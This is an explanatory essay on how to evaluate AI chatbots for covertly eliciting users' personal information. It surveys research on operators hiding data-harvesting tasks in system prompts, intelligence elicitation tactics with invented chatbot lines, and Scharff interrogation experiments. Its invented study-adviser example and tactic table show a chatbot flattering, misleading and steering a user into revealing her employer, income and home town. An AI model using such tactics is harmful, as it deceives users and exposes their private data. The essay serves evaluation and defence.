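# Evaluating AI Systems for Covert Elicitation of Personal Information from Users

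## What is covert elicitation, and when does a chatbot's question count as it?

Covert elicitation means seeking information from someone through conversation while hiding the attempt, the reason for it, or how much that person has already revealed. Intelligence officers practise it, and security agencies warn their staff about it. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* describes a way of collecting facts "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". A chatbot can use the same method to seek personal information from its users, meaning any fact about an identifiable person, from age and hobbies to health, income and passwords.

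In an invented example, a company instructs its study-advice chatbot to find out users' employers, incomes and home towns. A nursing student asks the chatbot how to prepare for a statistics exam while working. It recommends short daily sessions, remarks that shift work must make them hard to keep up, and asks where she works so that it can plan around her shifts. She names a supermarket warehouse. The chatbot then mentions that some students cut their hours before an exam and asks whether she could afford to. She answers that she couldn't on £1,400 a month. Later it recommends flashcards for long journeys and asks whether she will be going home before the exam, and she replies that the train to Carlisle takes two hours. By the end of the conversation, she has a usable study plan and the company has all three pieces of information.

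The exchange was covert because the chatbot gave a study-related excuse for every question. The study plan depended on which evenings she had free, whether she could free any more, and how long she would sit on a train, but not on her employer's name, her wage or the name of the town. The chatbot worded its questions about the plan so that her answers would also include these more valuable details, and she never learned that anyone was keeping a list of them.

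### Models, operators and users

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Its developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, then trains it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to respond to questions as an assistant would. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window.

An operator, rather than the model's developer, often offers the chatbot to the public. The operator, which may be a business or a single person, builds a product on the model and writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. The prompt might tell the model to act as a study adviser and to recommend the operator's own courses. The user is the person typing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the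 same roles, and under it Claude should assume that the user may be unable to see the operator's instructions.

Hidden instructions are often harmless. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that uses the system prompt to tell its chatbot not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers do not mistake a remark for a forecast of delays. Evaluators can therefore conclude little from a hidden instruction until they know its content.

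In AI testing, "elicitation" also means drawing out what a model can do, for instance by trying different prompts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "elicitation conditions" to mean the conditions under which a tester observes a model. In covert elicitation, the model instead draws information out of a person.

### Who might want the information

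The clearest case of covert elicitation involves a malicious operator. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot whose system prompt makes it ask for personal facts during ordinary conversation. The operator needs little technical skill, since several platforms let anyone publish a chatbot by writing a prompt. OpenAI's GPT Store alone held more than three million chatbots when the paper was written. The operator might want the facts for fraud, stalking or political targeting.

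An ordinary business can have a milder version of the same motive. It may sell advertising, set a different price for each customer, or want the conversations as training data. Its staff may think of the questions as market research and never consider how the person answering would see them.

The motive can also arise in training, without anyone writing a hidden instruction. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, added a reward for learning about the user. Their aim was benign: a tutor that discovers how a pupil learns best, and a fitness adviser that discovers a client's age, personality and injuries. At each turn $t$ the model holds a belief $b_t$, a set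 of probabilities over the kinds of person the user might be, and a function $\phi$ scores how good that belief is. The added reward is

$$\gamma\,\phi(b_{t+1}) - \phi(b_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. A question that sharpens the model's picture of the user thus pays off at once. In conversations with simulated users, models with this reward uncovered more about the user than models trained without it.

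Under a known theorem, adding a reward of exactly this form does not change which policy is best overall, so a perfectly trained model would pursue facts only as far as they improved its advice. Real training is imperfect, though, and the theorem no longer applies if a developer rewards knowledge of the user itself instead of the discounted change in it. The added reward also doesn't depend on whether the user knows why a question came up. Nothing in the paper suggests that these tutors hid anything, but a developer can reward a model for learning about users without ever deciding how open it should be about doing so. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note that a model could also pick up manipulative habits its designers never intended by imitating human writing that contains them or by being trained on approval or clicks.

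### The public task and the hidden task

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes the malicious-operator case formally. The chatbot has a public task $T_p$, such as being a helpful travel assistant, and a hidden task $T_h$, which in the paper is extracting private information. The system prompt combines the two, $S = (T_p, T_h)$, and only the adversary can read it. In each round $i$, the user sends a message $m_i$ and the model writes two responses. The hidden response $r_i^h$, which only the model's host sees, might contain guesses about the user's age or city. The public response $r_i^p$ goes to the user and steers the conversation to refine those guesses. In the student's case, a hidden response might have recorded the warehouse and marked the income as still unknown. The attack succeeds if the model carries out $T_h$ without the user ever becoming aware of it.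 Staab and colleagues tested this setup only in simulation.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, kept the two-task prompt but changed the criterion of success. The user must state the targeted information, and the chatbot's way of drawing it out must go unnoticed. If a user describes her commute in detail without naming her city, and the model guesses the city correctly, the attempt succeeds by Staab and colleagues' criterion but fails by Zhang and colleagues'.

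The description fits an operator who has written down a hidden goal, but it fits poorly when a model has a learned habit of asking for personal information, because the prompt then contains no $T_h$. It also leaves open whether a given hidden task wrongs anybody. The same formalism would cover an operator who tells a tutoring model to work out quietly whether the user is a beginner, so that it can pitch its explanations at the right level.

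### Three tests

A definition for use in evaluation should catch the learned habit along with the written instruction, and should let the tactful tutor go. Three tests do this reasonably well, provided that all of them must hold at once:

- The necessity test: the chatbot seeks a personal fact that it could do the user's task without.
- The concealment test: the chatbot or its operator hides the purpose of the seeking or the amount collected, or hides the seeking altogether.
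- The objection test: the user would object on learning what they hid.

The necessity test comes from data minimisation, a principle of data protection law. Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, limits personal data to what is "necessary in relation to the purposes for which they are processed". The British data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to work out the minimum they need and hold no more. The definition departs from the law only in measuring need against the task that the user brought, rather than the purpose that the organisation has specified. An organisation with a broad enough purpose can claim to need a great deal. The necessity test also applies to the level of detail. The student's adviser, for example, needed her shift pattern but not the name on her payslip.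 Measuring need in a transcript is harder, and people can disagree about it.

Most small talk would fail the necessity test if that test were used alone. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, rejects equating privacy with data minimisation for much the same reason, arguing that gathering or sharing information about people is not wrong in itself.

The concealment test comes from theories of manipulation. In one influential account, quoted by Carroll and colleagues, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting weak points in how they decide. People generally know when someone is trying to persuade them, but a person who doesn't know they are being influenced cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. Akbulut and colleagues similarly treat transparent goals as a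 feature of rational persuasion rather than manipulation.

Critics rightly reply that much manipulation happens in the open. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives the guilt trip as the classic example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes making someone feel guilty among its opening examples. But this objection does little to undermine a definition of *covert* elicitation. A chatbot that openly nags a user into revealing her salary does something wrong, but it doesn't elicit the information covertly.

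The test should include the amount of information collected because small facts can identify a person when combined. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work showing that location, gender and date of birth are enough to single out about half the population of the United States. Someone who mentions those three facts on different days may not realise that she has nearly identified herself.

Under this definition, concealment depends on what the chatbot and operator do. Carroll and colleagues instead define covertness by how unaware the person is of the influence, and in both formal accounts of the two-task chatbot, it succeeds only if the user is unaware. An evaluation does better to separate the chatbot's and operator's conduct from the user's awareness. If a user sees through the study adviser, it has still tried to elicit her income covertly.

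The objection test draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) introduced the theory to explain why people resent some uses of their information even when it isn't secret. Under this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information, and each social setting has its own norms about which flows are appropriate. A norm has five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal compulsion. For example, American taxpayers think it normal to report their earnings to the tax authority, but most people would not ask a colleague how much they earn. The type of information is the same in both cases, but the recipient and the transmission principle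 differ.

In the student's case, she is both subject and sender. She thinks the recipient is a study adviser and the condition is that the facts serve her study plan. The actual recipient is a company compiling a profile, under a condition she doesn't know about. Nissenbaum observes that people commonly react to a breach of such norms with surprise, shame or anger, and the objection test uses that reaction as a sign that someone has breached a norm.

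Hiding the purpose of a question isn't enough to make it covert elicitation. A friend who asks questions to get ideas for your birthday present may hide the reason for asking, but hardly anyone would mind on finding out. Anthropic uses a comparable hypothetical when it tells Claude never to deceive users in ways "that they would object to", whatever the operator's instructions.

One weakness of the test is that some users object to everything while others have given up objecting, so the evaluator has to decide whose reaction counts. The typical user of that kind of service seems the sensible choice. Researchers can find out what typical users think by showing people short scenarios that vary the five parameters. Nissenbaum reports from two large studies of this kind that people attend to all five, and that they interpret a scenario in different ways when one is missing. So *Would you mind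 telling a chatbot your income?* is a poor survey question, because it leaves out who ends up with the answer and on what terms. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found support for applying the framework to chatbots, with particular attention to the transmission principle.

A deeper worry is that a whole population might grow used to surveillance and stop objecting. Nissenbaum's answer is to give prevailing norms the benefit of the doubt but still ask whose interests they serve, whether they fit with values such as autonomy, and whether they support the purpose of the setting.

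A user who answers a question might still object. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play people who held private information and people who wanted it. The holders gave it to those with a right to it, but also to some without one. The participants were models, not people, but the difference between disclosing information and being right to disclose it is easy to recognise.

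### Hard cases

A medical chatbot that asks where a patient hurts, when the pain began, and what other medicines they take is seeking some of the most sensitive personal information. Its questions pass the necessity test because it could not do its task without the answers. The GDPR requires data to be adequate as well as limited, so a medical chatbot that did not ask about other medicines would collect too little to meet that requirement.

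Suppose the operator then sells the answers to an advertiser. The sale is a serious wrong. It breaks the rule in Article 5 against incompatible further use and, as Nissenbaum points out, it undermines medicine, since patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away. Under the definition, however, the chatbot did not covertly elicit the symptoms. An operator could even offer a free symptom checker only to harvest symptoms, and the definition would not cover this. An evaluation that looked only at conversations could not detect it either, because the harvesting chatbot asks the same questions as a legitimate one.

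"Where are you from?" is harder to classify because so much depends on context. A study adviser doesn't need the answer. Between two strangers on a train, the question is a courtesy, partly because each can ask it of the other. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras in public places, which remove reciprocity because passers-by can see one another but not whoever is watching the screen. A chatbot has no home town to offer in exchange. It is doubtful that people have a settled norm about friendly questions from machines, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) allows that where no norm governs a flow of information, there may be no answer as to whether it is appropriate. If the chatbot asks once and drops the subject, the question is best judged not to count as covert elicitation. But if the operator has instructed the chatbot to ask and stores the answer in a profile, the question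 meets the concealment test, and most users would probably object.

The necessity test rules out very little for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, because knowing and remembering almost any fact about a person's life helps a companion to be good company. Users may not realize how much the service has stored or where it may turn up again. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes how an AI system's memory can carry facts that a user appropriately shared in one setting, such as health advice, into another with different norms, and argues that an assessment of harm must also cover what happens after collection. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that its participants had detailed views about the assistant as a recipient of their information but much less detailed views about the platform behind it. A user may therefore judge a disclosure by the friend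 she seems to be talking to and give little thought to the company. A companion that only remembers what she volunteers is not eliciting information. One that steers her towards talking about her savings or her employer, and hides how much it is storing, meets all three tests. A page where she could read and delete everything stored would show her the amount, but the purpose would still be hidden.

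A study adviser chatbot that asks outright for a user's salary is intrusive, but the question is not covert if the chatbot truthfully adds that the operator wants the figure for advertising. If it gives no reason, users can see that it is seeking the information but not why. Zhan and colleagues built a chatbot of this sort, which openly asked for personal information at every turn, and they class it as the most overt of their malicious designs. Its users could see each request but not that the system had been set up to collect personal data, so by the concealment test it is still a mild case of covert elicitation. A single label of "covert" would group this chatbot with far stealthier ones, so it is better for an evaluator to record separately whether a chatbot hid the seeking, the purpose or the amount.

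People also volunteer a lot of personal information to chatbots. Zhan and colleagues cite an analysis that found private medical records and payslips in shared ChatGPT conversations. A user who pastes in a payslip to have the tax explained has disclosed her income, but the chatbot has not elicited it. If the chatbot explains the tax and then says it wonders whether her partner earns about the same, it has begun to seek information, even though it hasn't phrased this as a question.

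A model can infer personal information without asking a question. In an example from Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly inferred where someone lived from an online complaint about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre particularly associated with Melbourne. Nissenbaum calls such derived facts higher-order data and asks whether the norms that govern the original facts are enough to govern what others derive from them. They may well not be, and people may object strongly to the derivation. Still, it is not elicitation if the model only reads what the user chose to write. It becomes elicitation when the chatbot brings up commuting *in order to* obtain clues about the city, as in the hidden task that Staab and colleagues formally describe. Evaluators should then assess the fact the chatbot was trying to obtain, even if the clue itself is harmless.

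### Whether intent is required

The phrase "in order to" implies intent, and writers on manipulation disagree about whether intent is essential. Carroll and colleagues describe the range of views. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a human manipulator have an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it, even if they don't realize they are manipulating anyone. Kenton and colleagues, writing about language models, leave intent out of their definition.

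It is best not to define covert elicitation as requiring conscious intent, since no test could establish that in a model. But the definition still needs a criterion for "seeking" information, or every stray question would count. Carroll and colleagues suggest a functional reading, on which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One of the more exact versions, by Ashton, depends on whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and stood to benefit from it. Foresight and benefit are hard to establish, however, because they depend on the system's internal model of the world and on what it values, and a tester cannot simply look these up in a language model.

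A tester who writes the system prompt can avoid this problem because the prompt contains the instruction. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal, either alone or with instructions to use specified manipulative cues, and counted the cues in its messages. They treat an attempt at manipulation as a harm even if it doesn't change what the person does. The same holds for elicitation, where three attempts to learn a user's income count even if all of them fail.

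When nobody has written an instruction, evaluators have to judge from the chatbot's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues propose checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change, an idea they take from Kenton and colleagues' work on identifying agents. To test the study adviser this way, evaluators could have the user dodge the question about home in some conversations and name her town in the first message in others. A chatbot that is trying to learn the town will tend to ask again in a different way when she dodges, and to drop the subject when she has already named it. Idle small talk should show much less of this pattern. Frequency is also evidence, since one question about a home town could be chance, but the same question in most of a hundred conversations about statistics exams is unlikely to be.

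Responsibility is a separate issue from detection. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute intention to an AI system through its designers, the product, the user or the system's foreseeable effects, the last of which resembles negligence. On that view, an operator who reads the logs, sees that the chatbot keeps collecting incomes that no study plan needs, and changes nothing cannot use the fact that nobody told the chatbot to ask as a defense.

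## How do trained interviewers get information without seeming to ask for it?

The study adviser in the invented example learned the nursing student's income without asking what she earned. Intelligence officers use similar methods, which the agencies that defend against them describe in leaflets. The FBI (2015) calls elicitation "usually non-threatening, easy to disguise, deniable, and effective". *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) for the staff of defence contractors, adds that the elicitor decides beforehand what information to obtain.

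Most of this guidance concerns military and commercial secrets, but personal facts are targets too. DCSA warns that foreign services look for personal details they can use in later approaches. The SECURE Center's guide for researchers, *What are elicitation attempts?* (2025), lists personal information alongside trade secrets.

### Tactics and the habits behind them

The agencies say elicitation works because of ordinary social habits. People like to be polite, to seem well informed and to feel appreciated. They also gossip, complain, assume that others are honest and underestimate the value of what they know. Each tactic exploits one of these habits. The table lists the tactics that could most easily come up in a chatbot conversation. The example lines are invented and continue the nursing student's case.

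| Tactic | Habit it relies on | How it might look in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | People say more about a subject when someone praises them | "Studying on top of shifts takes real discipline. I bet they rely on you there." |
| Deliberate false statement | People correct mistakes | "Warehouse jobs all pay the minimum wage, so you won't have much to spare." |
| Offering a confidence | People feel they owe something in return | "Between you and me, a lot of students here are behind on their rent." |
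| Feigned ignorance | People like to explain what they know | "I've never really understood how night-shift pay works." |
| Bracketing | People will narrow down someone else's estimate | "Rooms near campus cost anything from £400 to £800, I imagine." |
| Criticism | People defend what they care about | "Employers like that never give students time off." |
| Good listener | People complain or boast to a sympathetic ear | "That sounds exhausting. It must be hard at home as well." |
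| Leading question | People answer honestly when a question seems honest | "Will your parents mind you studying late?" |
| Oblique reference | People overlook what a harmless detail gives away | "Is there a quiet library within walking distance?" |

Several of these lines contain no question. If the chatbot says that all warehouse jobs pay minimum wage, the student may correct it with her actual pay and remember the figure as something she volunteered. An evaluator who marked only the questions about money would miss the attempt. The line about her parents does ask a question, but it also assumes that she lives with them, and she will probably confirm or correct that more valuable detail whatever she says about studying late.

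Elicitors also plan the order of a conversation. In a tactic the FBI calls "macro to micro", the elicitor starts with the economy, moves to government spending and then to defence cuts, and finally asks how those cuts would affect the listener's own programme. A skilled elicitor then steers the conversation back to general topics. A chatbot could move from the cost of living to the student's rent and then back to exam technique, without any single message looking odd.

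The collection may also take far longer than one conversation. DCSA stresses the collector's patience, because unclassified details gathered over a long period can add up to what an adversary wanted. DCSA's *BTAC Bulletin* (2025) applies the same reasoning to personal details people post online, which may seem harmless individually.

These lists are less useful for proving that someone is eliciting information. In a 2013 leaflet, the US Naval Criminal Investigative Service (NCIS) asks how to tell a purposeful conversation from an innocent one and answers, "You don't know, really." The problem is worse with chatbots, because an assistant may praise its users, sympathise with them and repeat their words when it isn't eliciting anything. A flattering message is therefore weak evidence of elicitation. Better evidence would be flattery, a false statement and a bracketed estimate that all bear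 on a single fact the user's task doesn't require.

The FBI and DCSA both recommend the reply "Why do you ask?" The question would also be a good probe for evaluators. A chatbot with a hidden purpose has to reveal it, avoid the question or give a false reason, and the last two are evidence of concealment.

The leaflets contain no figures on how often any of these tactics works. Such figures come from psychologists' experiments, which have focused on the methods of one wartime interrogator.

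### The Scharff technique

Hanns Scharff (1907–1992) questioned hundreds of captured American and British pilots at the Luftwaffe's interrogation centre at Oberursel. *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) recounts that he began by watching his colleagues and studying how the prisoners resisted them. The prisoners tried to say little and to work out what the interrogator was after so that they could withhold it, but they saw no point in denying what the Germans already knew. Scharff based his approach on these observations. One of his prisoners, Colonel Hub Zemke, was certain that Scharff had got something out of him but hadn't "the slightest idea what".

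Researchers have turned Scharff's practice into a set of tactics, four in the early experiments and five in later ones. Two of them shape the whole interview. The interviewer is friendly and respectful, and doesn't press for information, asking only a few open-ended questions. Limiting questions helps hide the interviewer's aims, because a specific question shows the source what the interviewer doesn't know.

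The central tactic is the illusion of knowing it all. The interviewer opens by recounting what he or she already knows about the subject. A source who wants to seem at all cooperative must then add to that account. The source may also assume that the interviewer knows much more, and so mention a fact as if the interviewer already knew it. The tactic exploits the prisoners' belief that there was no point in hiding what the other side already knew.

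Interviewers seem to come across as more knowledgeable when they start sharing facts without first announcing how much they know. May and Granhag (2016), in *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information*, tested this in two experiments with 60 people each. Participants telephoned a supposed police contact about an invented terrorist group. The contact recited seven general facts about the group and then broke off to take another call, so participants had no chance to reveal anything. For some participants, the contact began by announcing that the police already had most of the important information. Those who heard no announcement credited the contact with more knowledge and searched less actively for gaps in it. The researchers had expected this because they thought the announcement would put people on the alert.

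Interviewers also make claims and wait for the source to confirm or deny them. For example, an interviewer who has heard that an attack will happen on either Friday or Monday might mention the attack on Friday instead of asking which day is correct. Agreeing with a claim feels less like giving information than answering a question does. In a transcript, the fact appears in the interviewer's words, and the source may say only "yes". An evaluator who searched only the user's messages for personal facts would miss it.

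The remaining tactic is to treat new information as familiar or unimportant when the source lets something valuable slip, and to carry on with the conversation. This is nearly impossible to recognise from one conversation, because an interviewer with no interest in the information behaves the same way.

### How researchers measure success

In this research, elicitation succeeds fully when the interviewer obtains new and accurate information, the source doesn't realise what the interviewer wanted, and the source underestimates how much new information they gave. An interviewer can achieve any one of these without the others, so researchers measure them separately.

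*Eliciting intelligence from sources* (Granhag, Montecinos and Oleszkiewicz, 2015) introduced the role-play that later experiments adapted. Participants read about a planned terrorist attack and then played a source in an interview. They were told to reveal neither too little nor too much, because the source needed help from the police but risked retaliation from the terrorist group for saying too much. In some later versions, the source held back because they sympathized with the group or had ties to it.

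To find out how much the sources thought they had given away, later experiments used two checklists. On one, sources marked every fact they believed they had revealed. On the other, they marked every fact they believed the interviewer had known beforehand. Write $R$ for the facts a source actually revealed and $K$ for the facts the interviewer actually knew beforehand. The true amount of new information is

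$$|R \setminus K|,$$

the number of facts in $R$ that are not in $K$. The source's own estimate is $|\hat{R} \setminus \hat{K}|$, where the hats mark the source's beliefs about the two sets. A source can therefore remember every word of the interview and still get the total wrong, by misjudging what the interviewer knew.

A source can reveal the same number of new facts under both techniques but overestimate that number under direct questioning and underestimate it under the Scharff technique. In a made-up example, the interviewer already knows four facts. Under direct questioning, the interviewer mentions none of them, and the source reveals six facts. The source believes all six are new, but the interviewer already knew two, so only four are. Under the Scharff technique, the interviewer recites the four known facts first. The source adds four new ones but assumes the interviewer already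 knew two of them, and so counts only two as new.

The number of questions probably matters too, since people tend to feel they contributed more after answering thirty questions than after agreeing with a few claims.

### What the experiments found

In the first test of the Scharff technique, Granhag and colleagues divided 93 participants among interviews that used the technique, only open questions, or only specific questions. On the main measure, the amount of new information obtained, the three methods did about equally well. Participants in the Scharff group found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to know. Both the Scharff and open-question groups gave lower estimates of how much they had revealed than the specific-question group did, so this difference may be due more to the absence of specific questions than to anything unique to the Scharff technique.

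According to May, the researchers blamed the way they had mixed the recital of known facts with the claims. In the next experiment, a telephone study with 60 participants, the interviewer finished the recital before making any claims. The researchers also changed the comparison to what the US Army calls the Direct Approach, a combination of open and specific questions that American military interrogators usually start with. This time the Scharff interviewer obtained more new information. Sources in the Scharff group underestimated how much they had revealed, while those who faced the Direct Approach overestimated it. But the two groups did not differ in how hard they found it to work out what the interviewer wanted.

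In *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014) interviewed 90 participants by telephone and compared claims the source was meant to confirm with claims the source was meant to deny. The Scharff technique again drew out more new information than the Direct Approach, and claims meant to be confirmed hid the interviewer's aims better than claims meant to be denied. In *On Eliciting Intelligence from Human Sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2014) tested 119 participants and found that correct claims produced more new information than either a mixture of correct and incorrect claims or the Direct Approach.

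That advantage is hard to use in practice. The experimenters knew which claims were correct because they had written the story. An interviewer who is unsure whether the attack will be on Friday or Monday will sometimes guess wrong, so the mixture is the more realistic test.

Not every later experiment found a gain in information. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources*, Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman gave 180 people, in groups of three, details of an attack and then interviewed each person alone. The Scharff technique and the Direct Approach obtained equal amounts of information. Luke (2020) combined the experiments in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* and found support for three effects: the Scharff technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable, and leads people to underestimate what they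 have revealed. The three effects do not include hiding the interviewer's aims, which fits the uneven results on that measure. Luke also calls for measures with a clearer link to practical outcomes. Granhag or Oleszkiewicz worked on nearly all of the experiments described here, so replications by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

### Police handlers and military officers

In most of these experiments, an interviewer followed a fixed script, but two training studies in Norway let professionals conduct the interviews in their own words. In *Eliciting information from human sources* (Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman, 2017), 64 police officers whose job was handling informants interviewed police trainees playing the sources. The half trained in the Scharff technique asked few or no questions. They seemed less eager for information than colleagues using their usual methods, and they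 collected more of it.

The military study had 37 intelligence officers. About half took a 150-minute course in the technique before the test, and the rest took it afterwards. In the test, each officer telephoned two students playing informants who knew about a planned bombing, and had up to twenty minutes with each. The officers' case file already contained 12 of the 42 facts in the story, leaving 30 to discover.

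The trained officers obtained an average of 9.8 new facts from each pair of students, compared with 8.3 for the untrained officers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the trained officers asked far fewer questions, about 7.5 per interview compared with 33.9. Across all the interviews, the number of questions an officer asked was almost unrelated to how much new information they obtained.

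Students who spoke to untrained officers thought they had revealed an average of 7.3 new facts, but they had revealed 4.2. Those who spoke to officers trained in the Scharff technique estimated 5.4 and had revealed 4.9, so on average their estimates were roughly accurate rather than too low. Even so, 35% of them underestimated how much they had revealed, compared with 13% of the students who spoke to untrained officers.

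What the students believed the officers already knew helps to explain this. They thought the trained officers had known 13.7 facts beforehand, close to the 12 in the case file, but that the untrained officers had known only 5.5. The trained officers had openly recited much of what they knew, so the students could tell fairly well which facts would be new to them.

The study also shows that people's sense of whether they have seen through an interviewer is unreliable. Students rated the untrained officers' aims as easier to understand than the trained officers' (5.3 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But when the researchers compared the facts students thought an officer wanted with the officer's own list, the two groups scored almost the same (0.37 and 0.36). Students who felt surer of an officer's aims were not reliably more accurate.

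### Whether forewarning helps

Sources might resist elicitation better if they know that interviewers exploit their assumptions about what the interviewer already knows. Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) tested this with 120 participants in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter‐interrogation strategies*. They advised half of the participants to consider carefully what the interviewer already knew and to offer only that. Interviewers then used either the Scharff technique or the Direct Approach with each participant.

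The advice made no visible difference. Forewarned sources revealed an average of 1.62 facts that the interviewer already knew, and the others revealed 1.65. The interviewing technique mattered more. Sources averaged 2.18 known facts under the Direct Approach and 1.08 under the Scharff technique, probably because the Scharff interviewer had already recited the known facts and left little reason to repeat them. Forewarned sources who faced the Scharff technique tried more resistance strategies, so they had taken in the advice, but it didn't help them give only known facts.

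The experiment gives little reason to expect that warnings to chatbot users would fail. The advice asked sources to judge what a stranger already knew and say nothing beyond it, which is difficult, and Rantamäki and colleagues suggest trying fuller training. A chatbot user has an easier defence, because she can usually decline to answer and still get help with her exam.

### How far this applies to chatbots

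The participants in these experiments were role-playing. Their secrets came from a briefing sheet, they knew that the other person wanted information, and the students in the military study could earn an extra 500 kroner by revealing neither too much nor too little. Even the professional interviewers were questioning trainees and students. Research on real informants can be done. *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* (Nunan, Stanier and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of 105 telephone calls between police handlers in England and Wales and their informants, but it studied rapport rather than Scharff's tactics.

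A chatbot user differs from a role-playing source in two ways that could have opposite effects on how much she reveals. She expects help and may not be guarding anything, so a chatbot may have little need for the tactics Scharff developed against prisoners determined to resist. It could ask for her employer's name, give a study-related excuse and get an answer. But she would be revealing her own secrets, which could make her more careful. A student who gives away the date of an imaginary bombing loses at most a small bonus, while a user who reveals a debt or an illness may regret it for years. The Scharff experiments can't show which difference matters more, so we shouldn't apply their numbers to chatbots.

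An interviewer needs accurate information to create the illusion of knowing it all. A chatbot meeting someone for the first time has none, but it may acquire some if the operator connects it to customer records or lets it remember earlier conversations. Similarly, the trained officers in the military study could use what the first student told them when they called the second. The second student credited them with knowing 15.4 facts, compared with 11.9 for the first.

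A model can also base its claims on its own guesses. In the attack Staab and colleagues described, the chatbot privately guesses personal facts from what the user writes. If it guesses that the nursing student comes from Carlisle, it can remark that trains to Carlisle are slow at weekends and see whether she agrees. The remark is an attempt at elicitation, and a reply such as "yes, they're awful" confirms the guess. Bracketing and deliberate false statements need even less knowledge, since a rough idea of what students earn or pay in rent is enough.

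The finding about underestimation applies less directly to chatbots. If the chatbot has no information about the user at the start, every personal fact she states is new, so she can't overestimate how much she revealed by mistaking an old fact for a new one, as sources did under direct questioning. She may still underestimate it because she loses count over a long conversation, assumes that the company already has her details, or doesn't notice that mentioning a two-hour train journey gives a clue to where her family lives. Evaluators can ask users how much they think they gave away, but they should not assume that users' errors will follow the pattern found in interrogation research.

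## Why do people tell a chatbot things they would keep from others?

Unlike Scharff's prisoners, most people who talk to a chatbot have few strong reasons to keep quiet, and they often tell it things they would hesitate to tell a colleague or a doctor. Psychologists call this self-disclosure, and they had studied it between people for decades before chatbots could hold a conversation. Some of their theories suggest that people will confide in a chatbot because it resembles a person, and others suggest that they will do so because it differs from one.

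### Disclosure between people

Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, holds that people become close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. Disclosure varies in breadth, the number of areas of life it covers, and depth, how intimate it is. People tend to begin with safe subjects such as hobbies and move towards fears and regrets if the exchange has been rewarding so far. The theory predicts that users will tell a chatbot more if it starts with small talk than if it opens with a question about debt, and that they will tell a companion chatbot more intimate things after months of use than on the first day.

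People are known to confide their troubles to a stranger on a train because they never expect to meet again. If a chatbot seems like that stranger, users may reveal intimate things within minutes, even though an operator can keep the conversation for years.

People also tend to respond to a personal disclosure with one of similar intimacy. Dindia reviews a meta-analysis of this reciprocity, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in *Sex Differences in Self-Disclosure, Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure, and Self-Disclosure and Liking*. A chatbot that discloses something first should therefore draw out more in return. It would also have an unfair advantage, because it can make up an admission, such as being behind on the rent, without the risk a person takes in making a real one.

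Collins and Miller's *Self-Disclosure and Liking* (1994), another meta-analysis, found that people like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like those they have confided in. So users are likely to tell a likeable chatbot more, and to like it a little more each time they do. An operator who wanted a user's secrets could therefore begin by asking for something trivial.

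These theories explain little about why someone would decide to answer a particular question. *A Disclosure Decision Model* (Omarzu, 2000) describes that decision as a series of steps. A person has a goal, such as approval, closeness or relief from distress, decides that disclosure could help reach it, and chooses someone to tell. The person then weighs the expected benefit against the risk. In the model, the benefit mainly affects how much people say and for how long, and the risk mainly affects how intimate their disclosures are. The model implies that people will tell a chatbot more if its questions seem useful and answering them seems safe.

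The nursing student in the invented example wants to pass an exam, and a question about her shifts looks useful for that. Answering is risky because of what the listener might think of her and what might happen to the information afterwards. A chatbot seems to remove most of the first risk, because a program won't look shocked or gossip with her manager. It doesn't reduce the second, and may increase it by keeping a word-for-word record. Someone who thinks of privacy mainly as avoiding embarrassment will therefore see a chatbot as safer than it is.

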